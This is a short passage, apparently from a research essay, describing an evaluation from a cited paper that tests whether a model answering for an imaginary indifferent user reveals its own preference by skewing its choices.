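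It would also help to test models on cases where indifference is known to be the correct answer. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) does this by having a model answer for an imaginary user whose preferences are described to it. The description might state, for example, that the user is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. The model then has to report what the description states, choose for the user from two options, or choose from a menu that includes indifference. If it reports the indifference correctly but picks the vivid finish nine times in ten when given only two options, its preference for vivid cannot have come from the user.
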